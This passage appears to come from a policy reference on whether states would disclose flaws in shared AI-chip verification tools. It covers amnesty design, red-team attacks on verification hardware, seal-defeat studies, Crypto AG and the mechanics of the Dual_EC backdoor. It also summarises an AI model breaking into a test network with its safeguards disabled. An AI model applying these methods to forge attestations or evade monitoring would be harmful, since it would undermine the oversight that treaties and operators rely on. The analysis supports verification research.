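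The threat of sanctions based on suspicion could also encourage A to disclose a flaw. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) models sanctions that other countries impose because they fear an outbreak, before one is confirmed. Similarly, if B already distrusts the chips and has ordered extra inspections, A has less to lose by confirming the flaw. B can use this approach only to a limited extent, because it would burden A even if A were hiding nothing.

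### Designing a state amnesty

The penalty and the reward are the two parts of A's calculation that a treaty can set directly. The following design borrows from aviation the ban on using a report as evidence, and from antitrust the preference for the first party to confess.

| What A reports | What the treaty waives | What A still owes |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw, within the deadline | All penalties, and any accusation that rests on the report alone | The full method |
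| A flaw, after the deadline | Most penalties, if A reports before anyone else does and before a formal challenge | A dated account of who knew, with access to those people |
| A flaw it used to cheat | Sanctions beyond the cost of undoing the gain | The forbidden model, its training records and a period with chips switched off |
| A flaw it planted | Part of the penalty, and no reward | A list of every other shared component its engineers worked on |

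A prompt report is the easiest to forgive, but the amnesty cannot control what B thinks of the report. The amnesty can require that any extra checks apply equally to both states, which did not happen in South Africa's case. It should also leave B free to use evidence from other sources. Otherwise, if A heard that B was about to expose it, A could file a report first and prevent B from raising the subject at all.

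Forgiving late disclosure gives A a reason to finish its report and keep it in a safe. A could hoard the flaw for three years and send the report on the day it feared exposure, much as most American cartel members applied for leniency after an investigation had begun. Reducing the waiver each month would give A a reason to hurry, but a state that had already hoarded a flaw for years would have the least reason to come forward. Limiting the waiver to the first report of each flaw avoids this problem, because A would know that B's laboratories were searching the same chips and that A would lose its protection if B reported first. The date on a sealed deposit could show which state was first, provided A cannot learn about B's deposit in time to beat it.

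Past cheating is harder to forgive. The 2.88 million chip-hours that A could hide in a month would cover ten training runs at the MIRI draft's limit, if its chips perform like H100s. If confession removed every penalty, A could train the forbidden model, confess and keep what it had learned. A therefore has to end up worse off than if it had never cheated, but better off than if B had caught it. The treaty could make A switch off 4,000 chips for two months, so that it would lose twice the hours it hid. It could also make A surrender the model, but nobody could be sure that A had not kept a copy, and its engineers would remember their results.

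Without any amnesty for cheating, a government that had cheated once could never report the flaw without confessing, so it would leave the flaw open for B to find. A partial amnesty is probably the better choice where the hidden run was small. But if the run produced a model that gave A a lasting military lead, A could not make up for it by idling any number of chips, and B would be unlikely to stay in the agreement on those terms.

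Fully forgiving planted flaws would remove most of the risk from sabotage, since A could put in a backdoor, use it for years and declare it when someone came close to finding it. But if planting were never forgiven, a new government that inherited a backdoor would have no safe way to close it. The parties could let each other declare planted flaws without penalty for a short period before the treaty takes effect, and offer only a reduced penalty afterwards. The waiver could also follow the FAA's five-year rule and exclude any state that the treaty body had recently found in breach.

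An exclusion for planted flaws also creates a risk for honest states. If B makes the chips and reports a mistake by its own engineers, A may call it a backdoor and demand the full penalty. The treaty should treat the flaw as a mistake unless A has other evidence of intent, such as design documents or testimony. Some saboteurs would escape punishment under that rule, but only by giving up the backdoor. A supplier should never collect a reward for flaws in its own components, because it would then profit from its own bad work.

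### Paying both sides to search

Much of this difficulty goes away if someone finds the flaw before it becomes a state secret. The parties can pay a red team, a group hired to attack a system, on condition that it publishes what it finds. The team would accuse nobody by reporting a flaw, because both states had asked for the search.

The start-up Lucid Computing is trying a version of this at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid builds and repairs the verification equipment, and the institute attacks it using its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Before testing began, the two were to agree on a protocol for publishing both negative and positive results.

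The first version fits two servers, each with eight H100 chips, with equipment to check where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The red team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, route traffic through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks, and promises to repair every flaw rated high or critical. The project runs for 18 months. Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack", because nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the equipment cannot detect chips that a state has not declared.

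Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives a similar account, but Amodo is an engineering firm in the same field. Neither company names the institute or the government that funds it, so outsiders cannot yet ask the funder whether the red team is as independent as Lucid says. Both accounts describe a design and its aims but report no results from the attacks. Lucid would gain commercially if its design became a standard, so the promise to publish failures is the part most worth checking. Lucid also offers researchers free data-centre space at a separate site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*.

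A and B could adapt the arrangement by splitting the cost and having each state's engineers attack equipment built by the other's. Before the tools go into use, the teams could publish all their findings, since no monthly account would yet depend on the tools. Once the tools are in use, new findings would have to go through the coordinator first.

Even with a joint search, either government could run a better-funded one in private. A might send its second-best engineers to the joint team and keep its best for its own laboratory. But neither government could keep a flaw secret once the joint team had found it, so the more thoroughly the team searched, the fewer flaws either could expect to keep to itself.

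## What states have done with known flaws in verification equipment and shared cryptography

Treaty designers have to guess how governments will behave once they know about a flaw. A binding duty to report adds little if rivals usually warn one another anyway, but a treaty cannot rely on voluntary disclosure if they almost never do. The closest evidence comes by analogy from nuclear inspection, where states have relied for decades on the same kinds of seals and radiation detectors, and from cryptography, where governments around the world have bought the same cipher machines and adopted the same standards.

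### The 244 seals

Nuclear inspectors cannot stay in a storeroom all year, so they close containers, doors and their own equipment cabinets with tamper-indicating seals. A seal is meant to show at the next inspection that somebody has been in, not to keep people out. Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. A seal that someone can defeat has a false-pass flaw.

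Roger Johnston led a team that looked for such flaws at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and later at Argonne National Laboratory. By 2005, the team had studied tamper detection for 13 years and had worked for more than two dozen government agencies and private companies (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Its largest published study covered 244 mechanical and electronic seal designs, whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19 per cent, or some 46 designs, played a role in nuclear safeguards. The reported attack times are for one person using only low-tech methods, according to Johnston and Warner's *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*.

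| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time needed to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones. Across 393 attacks, the correlation between a seal's price and attack time was 0.10, and each extra dollar in price added about a quarter of a second.

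The figures leave out rehearsal, and they come from specialists who may be much quicker than a first-time cheat. The team also had an interest in the result, because it had designed more than 20 seals itself. American officials use "safeguards" to mean protecting their own nuclear material from theft as well as treaty inspection, so not all 46 designs were used by treaty inspectors. But inspectors may not be good at spotting tampering that a seal fails to reveal. At a symposium in California in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages, some of which a college student on the team had opened, and did no better than chance.

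### How officials took the news

Johnston (2001) wrote in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that most current seals appeared highly vulnerable to simple, rapid attacks. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) then reported in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they had quickly defeated every one of at least 20 seals then in nuclear use. They published their results as totals and averages, warning users about seals in general without showing a cheat which model to attack.

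In *Tamper Detection for Safeguards and Treaty Monitoring*, Johnston (2001) recalled several occasions when he showed security staff how to defeat their seal and they asked, or even ordered, him not to tell their managers. Other users, who had believed their seals were close to perfect, overreacted when they saw one fail and considered giving up seals altogether. Around 2010, Johnston and his colleague Jon Warner were offering seal designs that they thought were much better, and they put "Nobody is interested in better seals" first on their list of obstacles.

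Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* gives some reasons why known flaws go unrepaired. A software company can send every customer a repair overnight, but a seal maker often does not know who its customers are. Officials also tend to see a repair as an admission of past negligence, so vague warnings rarely lead to one, and detailed warnings help attackers. Johnston and Warner add in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that organisations sometimes ignore, ostracise or punish the person who raises the problem.

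All of this is the team's account of its clients, who have not given their own. If it is accurate, the officials preferred not to know about flaws even though they were on the same side as the finder and had no wish to cheat. A reporting clause would have to address this kind of silence as well as calculated secrecy, since a government cannot report a flaw that its own guards have hidden from their superiors.

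Americans also had a legitimate reason to keep quiet about flaws in shared seals. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, found that the IAEA had adopted two seals, the metal cup seal and the T-1, that Americans had developed for domestic use. American laboratory staff said they had modified the designs first, but Johnston and Maerli judged the changes very minor. Telling the agency's member states about a weakness in either seal might therefore also have revealed a weakness in the security of American nuclear stores.

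Johnston's disclosure model scores a flaw on 18 factors, and a high score favours publication. Four of them are easy to score for the key-extraction flaw in A's and B's chips. The likely adversary is known (0 points out of 100), only two organisations depend on the tool (20 out of 200), the repair is very expensive (0 out of 200), and there are about as many possible cheats as honest users (100 out of 200). Together these come to 17 per cent of the points available for the four factors. If the other factors scored about the same, the recommendation would be to tell only "the relevant good guys" in private, but in a two-party treaty the only one to tell is B, which is also the likely adversary.

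### A lecture in Moscow

In September 2006 Johnston spoke in Moscow to a joint American and Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices. In his slides, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), he gave his hosts the averages in the table above, including the share of seals with a role in nuclear safeguards. Most of the talk was about how to run an assessment. He advised the group to recruit sceptical and inventive people, to start while a device is still being designed, to send the findings uncensored to senior officials and not to punish anyone for them. He described attacks by broad category and did not name any seal model.

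An American weapons laboratory taught specialists from Russia, a former enemy, how to look for flaws in seals and told them how often it had succeeded, but gave them no working attacks. The Russians could then test their own seals, or any American seal they could buy. A and B could do the same with their chips. If A announced that its laboratory had beaten 12 of the 40 components it tested, B would know how far to trust them but would still have to find the flaws itself. The drawback, which Johnston had already encountered in the United States, is that general warnings seldom get anything repaired.

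The lecture is weak evidence about rivals. Johnston could speak freely partly because his audience was not trying to cheat him. The United States was then paying to help Russia protect its nuclear material, and both governments feared thieves. In treaty monitoring, as Johnston and colleagues had pointed out the year before, the adversary is the state that signed the treaty, and it can draw on a whole nation's experts.

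### Testing before deployment

The IAEA will not deploy a new seal or instrument until it has come through a vulnerability assessment. These assessments used to happen late in development, when a bad result could waste years of work and a lot of member states' money. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston et al., 2010) explains that the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested in 1998 that assessors work alongside designers from the beginning. The agency's improved adhesive label seal, VOID-3, came out of that process. Working this way costs more and takes longer, but designers can still change the seal when assessors find a flaw.

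Nobody gains from hiding a flaw at this stage, as with a jointly hired red team. It is also encouraging that a Russian institute proposed the idea and an American laboratory helped carry it out for an international agency.

Early testing does not help with flaws that turn up later. Johnston told his Moscow audience to reject any assessment that found no vulnerabilities and not to treat assessment as a test to pass, but the IAEA's rule makes it one. Like the security staff Johnston met, an agency that has certified a seal has a reason not to welcome the discovery of another flaw. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, still thought that seals and standard encryption gave the data from safeguards equipment too little protection.

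### Who may open the box

Whichever side supplies the inspection equipment, the other has to trust it. Arms-control specialists use "authentication" to mean the inspector's check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. "Certification" is the check by the inspected state, or host, that the equipment is safe and does not record secrets. Each side fears what the other could do during its check.

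Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, an inspecting state that brought its own equipment had to send it to the host 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own building between uses. Inspectors then checked little more than whether the neutron detectors responded to a test source. This was tolerable because the treaty allowed only simple measurements, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors have greater doubts about equipment that the host builds and runs. Johnston and Warner suspected that nobody could make such a device convincing to inspectors who wanted to measure real warheads.

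The United States and Britain, though allies, disagreed over these checks when they rehearsed dismantling a warhead in 2010 and 2011, with one team as host and another as monitor. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a Federation of American Scientists post, summarises the review that Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell wrote for Los Alamos in 2016. The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they ran a test or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts wanted an equal say because a botched test could make an honest state look guilty. The monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling", and when they refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity.

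A monitor that has found a flaw is in an even more awkward position. If it stops using a device without saying why, the host may suspect a pretext, but explaining would show the host how to exploit the device. Two friendly governments could not settle this in an exercise with nothing at stake. A and B would need to write down beforehand which decisions an inspector must explain, and to whom.

Engineers can reduce the inspector's dependence on trust. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose that the inspector run the equipment through a secret, random sequence of settings before handing it over, and repeat the sequence when it comes back. They tried this on a gamma-ray detector with a small radioactive source, taking 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. Since radioactive decay is random, the two runs never match exactly.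 For each pair of measurements they therefore computed

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σⱼ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j on the first and second run, and J is the number of channels, here 1,024. The result is close to 1 if only chance separates the runs, and much larger if something else has changed.

The researchers then tampered with the detector's software in two ways. One version inflated the count by a tenth during the hour set for the inspection, which would have hidden the removal of a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. On the second run, 38 of the 100 measurements exceeded the alarm level of 2. The other version adjusted any unexpected total towards the expected one. In that trial, 70 measurements exceeded the alarm level, which the researchers had raised to 4 because the detector had drifted more between runs. Without tampering, the first trial had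 no alarms and the second had one, apparently a false alarm as the detector started up.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which used a caesium source, would have missed software that activated only in the presence of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. They see the method as one tool among many. It has a further limit for AI chips, because repeating a secret sequence can expose a change made after the first run but not a weakness that was in the device all along. If A has learned to extract a chip's key, the chip would still behave the same way on both runs.

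### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had its engineers rig many of the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018. While mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, the United States was reading the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo.

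After the Falklands War of 1982, one Crypto AG customer, Argentina, suspected that its enemies had been reading its traffic and asked the company about it. Crypto AG sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who conceded that an old voice scrambler was probably insecure but said that the company's main machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company. A state might get a similar answer under the draft AI agreement that lets a party raise a concern and demand a reply within days.

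Governments shared knowledge of these flaws with their allies. *Maximator* (2020), by Bart Jacobs, describes a secret alliance of Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, in which Germany gave its partners information about rigged machines so that they could read the traffic too. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the manufacturer Crypto AG. Rivals who want neutral ground usually choose Switzerland, yet its own service kept the secret for a quarter of a century, which is a warning for any plan to have a neutral country's laboratory confirm flaws.

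The case is a loose analogy for verification. The customers had no agreement with the CIA and were not checking on it. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought its machines. Equally wary rivals might refuse a verification tool from the other side, or take it apart before relying on it.

### Dual_EC

Dual_EC is closer to a shared tool, because it was a public standard that the American government recommended to its own agencies and to everyone else. It generates the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006, and the NSA had supplied two of its constants, P and Q.

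P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s, publishes most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ as its random output, and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, then compute d(sQ) = sP, which gives the next secret and every later output. Whoever chose the points could have picked d first and computed P from Q.

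In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out at a conference that Dual_EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could contain a backdoor. They did not accuse anyone of having put one there. NIST left the standard in place for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and the New York Times identified Dual_EC as one of them. NIST then advised against using it, and in 2014 announced that it would remove it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

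The firewall maker Juniper Networks used the Dual_EC random number generator with its own value for the constant Q. In 2012 an intruder changed that value in Juniper's code, so that anyone who knew the secret number matching the new Q could read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper did not announce the intrusion until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had linked it to a Chinese state-backed group. A state that puts a backdoor in a shared tool and holds the only key therefore still risks someone else altering the backdoor for their own use.

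The NSA also lost trust because of the affair. When it proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, delegates from countries including American allies resisted. The standards body rejected the ciphers in 2018, although nobody had shown that either contained a backdoor.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Suspicion of another American standard lasted longer and seems to have been mistaken. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which computers all over the world now use. The standard's designers had derived several of the curves by scrambling starting numbers, called seeds, so that nobody could choose a curve with a hidden weakness. But the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. If it knew of a weakness that affected, for example, one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak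 curve.

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal version of its AI model had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. People had spent years following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). A backdoor is now much less plausible, because a seed that came straight from a generator does not look like one chosen through a long search.

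For 26 years the NSA could not clear itself because it had apparently kept no record of how it generated the seeds. The suspicion was reasonable after Dual_EC. The answer came to light only because the NSA's method was so crude. If it had used a good source of randomness, the seeds would have been untraceable, and the question might never have been answered.

A and B could avoid this with little effort. Each would choose a random number and hand over a fingerprint of it, as in the sealed deposit. After both had done so, they would reveal their numbers and combine them to produce the tool's constants. Neither state could steer the result, so neither would have to explain decades later how the constants were chosen.

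### Cases that nobody recorded

In none of these episodes did a state tell a rival about a specific flaw in equipment that each used to check the other. Such disclosures may still have happened, because the public record is a poor sample. The Crypto AG and Dual_EC operations became public through leaks, in Crypto AG's case after half a century. Other operations may still be running, or may have ended without being revealed. Quiet disclosures would be just as hard to see. If one government warned another about a bad seal and the two replaced it, neither would gain by announcing that its inspections had been unreliable.

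Users of seals often told Johnston that nobody had ever defeated theirs, and he replied that a successful defeat is by definition one that nobody notices. Similarly, historians cannot work out what share of the flaws they find states disclose, because they do not know how many flaws states have found.

The cases also differ in who relied on the flawed technology. The CIA did not depend on Crypto AG's machines, so it lost nothing by leaving them weak, whereas A depends on the same chips as B. Dual_EC is closer to A's case, but the NSA presumably believed that it alone held the key. The seal studies concern accidental flaws, as in A's case, but the finders worked for agencies that wanted the seals to hold. Nobody has documented a state that found an accidental flaw in a tool on which it also relied and then had to choose between repairing it and cheating. The IAEA's files might come closest,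 since they should show which seals and instruments failed assessment after years of development and how the member states that had paid for them reacted.

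## Whether silence pays, and whether it can be detected

Nobody has documented a state deciding whether to disclose such a flaw, but treaty designers can work out when it would benefit from keeping quiet. That depends mainly on how soon the rival is likely to find the same flaw and on the chance that somebody exposes the secret. The best estimates of rediscovery come from ordinary software, and the chance of exposure is largely guesswork.

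### What a secret flaw is worth

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose A has found a flaw and told nobody. Six quantities determine what the secret is worth to A:

- *v*, the benefit A gets each year from having it
- *λ*, the rediscovery rate, here the yearly chance that B finds the flaw too
- *L*, what A loses if B does
- *d*, the yearly chance that somebody exposes A's secret
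- *F*, the penalty A then pays
- *ρ*, the discount rate, by which A values a benefit next year less than the same benefit today

If *H* is the value of hoarding, then

ρH = v − λ(L + H) − d(F + H)

The left side is the yearly return that an asset worth *H* should bring. On the right, A collects *v*. With chance *λ* it loses *L* and the hoard itself, and with chance *d* it loses *F* and the hoard. Rearranging gives

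H = (v − λL − dF) / (ρ + λ + d)

Reporting is worth *R* − *C* to A, where *R* is any reward and *C* is the harm A suffers by reporting, such as revealing its methods and casting doubt on its past accounts. A hoards if *H* is larger than *R* − *C*.

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, that B would exploit the flaw if it found it, and that either event ends the hoard. It also assumes that the maker repairs the flaw as soon as A reports it, which is optimistic for a chip. If the repair takes years, reporting protects A much less.

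Let *v* = 10, *L* = 100, *F* = 50, *d* = 0.02 and *ρ* = 0.05, so A loses ten years' worth of benefit if B discovers the flaw. If *λ* is 0.057, A expects to lose 5.7 a year to B's discovery and 1 to exposure. That leaves 3.3, and *H* is 3.3 / 0.127, or about 26. If *λ* is 0.20, the expected losses exceed the benefit by 11 a year, and *H* is about −41. *H* changes sign at *λ* = 0.09. If A neither gains nor loses by reporting, it should report once B has more than a 9 per cent chance a year of finding the flaw.

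The treaty's terms change that threshold. A keeps quiet until *λ* reaches 0.13 if reporting leaves it worse off by 20, but reports once *λ* passes about 0.063 if reporting brings a net reward of 20. Penalties have to be heavy to deter hoarding when exposure is unlikely. At *λ* = 0.057, hoarding remains A's better choice until the expected penalty, *dF*, reaches 4.3. That requires a penalty of 215, more than twice what A loses if B finds the flaw, when the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, but only 50 when the chance is 8.6 per cent.

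### Why an honest state has little to gain

The yearly benefit of a false-pass flaw is that it lets a state cheat, which is worth little to a state that does not want to. If the flaw is worth 10 a year to a state that would use it every year, and A would use it only in a crisis that has a one-in-ten chance of occurring each year, then A's *v* is 1. The expected penalty cancels this out, so *H* cannot be positive even if B has no chance of finding the flaw. At *λ* = 0.057, *H* is about −45.

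A should then report unless it would lose more than 45 by doing so. It could lose that much if B responded by rejecting two years of A's accounts. An honest state that stays silent therefore probably does so because it fears the consequences of reporting, and an amnesty would help more than a larger penalty.

For a leak flaw, *v* may be close to 10 even if A has no plan to cheat, because the intelligence is useful every year. The estimated benefit also depends on who calculates it. A's intelligence agency may count the information it collects and ignore *L*, which falls on the whole government.

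### Stockpiling as a game

The formula treats B's discovery as an accident, but B also chooses what to do with the flaws it finds. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two hostile states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw either stockpiles it or tells the maker, who repairs it at once. The finder cannot tell whether the other state already has the flaw. If only one state stockpiles it, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each also loses *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, because criminals can use the open flaw. If both stockpile it, the advantages cancel out and each loses *δ*. If either reports it, both get 0.

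When the two states are equally skilled, both stockpile if *δ* is below one third. Above that, one reports and the other stockpiles. Both report only in the extreme case where *δ* is 1. This is because, if B always reports the flaws it finds, any flaw still open is one B has not found. A can then safely stockpile it, since at worst B will find it later and have it repaired.

Moore and colleagues then varied the chance *r* that the second state finds the same flaw, and found that a higher *r* makes stockpiling less attractive. For equally skilled states, their game implies that both stockpile as long as *δ* is below (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*). That limit is 0.82 at *r* = 0.1, about the best estimate for Windows at the time, and 0.11 at *r* = 0.8. They thought *r* might be close to 1 for the systems that control refineries and power grids, because everyone knows these are insecure. Attested chips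 could also have a high *r*, since both states would study them intensively.

The game includes no agreement between the states and no penalty for stockpiling. It also assumes that being the only state to hold a flaw is always worth more than the harm an open flaw does, which may not be true for a verification tool. If holding a flaw alone is worth *a* instead of 1, A gains *a* − *δ* by stockpiling while B reports, so mutual reporting is stable when *a* is less than *δ*. Two states that both wanted the agreement to work could report everything without a threat of punishment, but neither can see how much the other values the power to cheat.

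In a second version of the model, the states attack with the flaws they keep, and the one that strikes first wins. A state that is quicker to attack than its rival then always attacks, however poor its skills. Moore and colleagues applied this result to a ban on cyberattacks that Russia had proposed. If the United States kept to the ban and Russia did not, the United States would report the flaws it found while Russia used its own. A duty to report flaws in verification tools faces the same objection. But the model leaves out retaliation and assumes that every attack succeeds.

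*Wannacry About the Tragedy of the Commons?* (Schulze and Reinhold, 2018) describes hoarding as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by hoarding, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither hoarded. Between equally skilled states, Moore and colleagues' first game fits this description only while *δ* is below one third. Above that, each state should report if the other stockpiles and stockpile if the other reports. The difference matters to a treaty designer because in a prisoner's dilemma neither state reports without enforcement, whereas in the other case one state reports anyway. In the game, however, the state that reports is the less skilled one, and Moore and colleagues concede that such a state would seldom have anything to share.

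Schulze and Reinhold use EternalBlue as their case and look to an international regime for a solution. In a later article, *The State of Cyber Arms Control*, Schulze sketched two versions of an international equities process but judged the idea "currently not feasible" because too many questions remained open. He also listed verification and a lack of political will among the obstacles to cyber arms control in general. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) argues that disclosing flaws is more promising, since it shortens the time attackers have to use them and takes away no one's capabilities. An agreement on AI verification would avoid some of these obstacles because it would cover a short list of tools and its parties would already have accepted inspections.

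A state that intends to cheat must decide when to use the flaw. Axelrod (2014) modelled this choice for secret flaws in general, given that using a flaw today may prevent its use later. Waiting until the stakes are high is better if the flaw is likely to remain usable, while using it now is better if others will probably find it soon. A higher rediscovery rate therefore pushes an honest state towards reporting and a dishonest one towards cheating at once.

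### How often two parties find the same flaw

The figure of 0.057 comes from a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which examined about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, 40 per cent of the flaws the group had targeted eventually became public, but the risk of independent discovery was only 5.7 per cent in the first year and under 1 per cent in the first 90 days. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public.

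The study has two weaknesses. It relies on data that one group chose to share, and the journalist Hanno Böck objected on his blog, hboeck, that companies whose records showed the opposite could have withheld them. It also counts only rediscoveries that became public, so if B found the flaw in A's chips and kept it secret too, data of this kind would not include B's discovery. The rate that matters to A could therefore be higher than 5.7 per cent.

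Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records of reported flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties found it before the fix became public, and mainly studied flaws the makers rated high or critical. The table shows their results and the RAND figure, with the value of *H* that the model gives if each share is treated as a yearly rate.

| Source of the flaws | Flaws examined | Share rediscovered | Value of hoarding, *H* |
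|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 57 | 3.5% | 52 |
| RAND's private collection | about 200 | 5.7% | 26 |
| Chrome, web browser | 1,798 | 10.8% | −10 |
| Firefox, web browser | 472 | 14.0% | −24 |
| Android, phone software | 352 | 21.9% | −45 |

The four kinds of software in *Taking Stock* together had a rate of 12.7 per cent, so the 0.20 in the worked example matches only Android. The paper's first version, from July 2017, gave higher figures, which Naked Security reported as 15 to 20 per cent within a year. That version wrongly counted duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system and repeated reports from the same person. The low rate for OpenSSL is also unreliable, because its records credited only one finder of Heartbleed, although two groups reported it within days of each other.

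These shares are not true yearly rates, because Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only between the first report and the repair, and a longer period would probably have revealed more. The model's constant *λ* also fits the timing badly, since more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in both Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If the same is true of chips, A's risk is highest just after its discovery, perhaps because a new technique or a change in the product has led several groups to examine the same part of it. But a flaw that has existed for years can still be found by two groups at almost the same time, as Heartbleed was.

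Evidence on flaws that governments hold is much thinner. Somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools, a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but Herr and colleagues warn that nobody knows what share of the agency's collection leaked. They also cite a 2015 simulation in which the rate was 9 per cent for new software and under 1 per cent for mature software. New verification tools would be closer to the new software.

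### What AI has changed

All these measurements predate AI systems that search for flaws on their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. According to Markovic's summary of the figures, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers still used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

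The flaws that AI finds also tend to be more serious. Half of those that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. The difference may come largely from what companies choose to examine with AI. The data also undercount the flaws AI finds, since the standard records have no label for them. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its publication.

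Google counted disclosures and attacks, but a rough calculation can connect those counts to how often two parties find the same flaw. If a tool has *N* flaws that are equally hard to find and B finds *n* of them each year, the yearly chance *λ* that B finds A's flaw is *n*/*N*, so doubling *n* doubles *λ*. Browsers and operating systems have so many flaws that even a large rise in discoveries may leave *λ* small. A verification chip and its software have far fewer. If they had 40 and B found four a year, *λ* would be 0.10, just past the point at which A should report. Repairing one flaw out of 40 also removes a larger share of the danger than repairing one out of 100,000. Ablon's Black Hat slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), make the related point that disclosing flaws in ordinary software may protect users only modestly if flaws are dense.

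The rate could also jump while A is still keeping its secret. On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had built the network to resist attack and had not planted any route into it, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

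The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A state searching for flaws in verification tools would also work without safeguards or defenders, so those two conditions matter less here than for an ordinary company. The test did not cover physical attacks on chips, which still need a laboratory, but much of a verification system is software, including the programs that check signatures and analyse network traffic. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

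Suppose A hoards a flaw while *λ* is 0.057, and two years later a new model raises B's rate to 0.20. If A foresees the change and reports the flaw just before it, without penalty, hoarding is worth about 6 instead of 26. If A does not foresee it and keeps hoarding, hoarding is worth about −26. A would have to judge both how good B's laboratories are today and how good B's AI systems will be in two years. Governments have found it hard to forecast the progress of even their own AI systems.

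### Whether similar models find the same flaws

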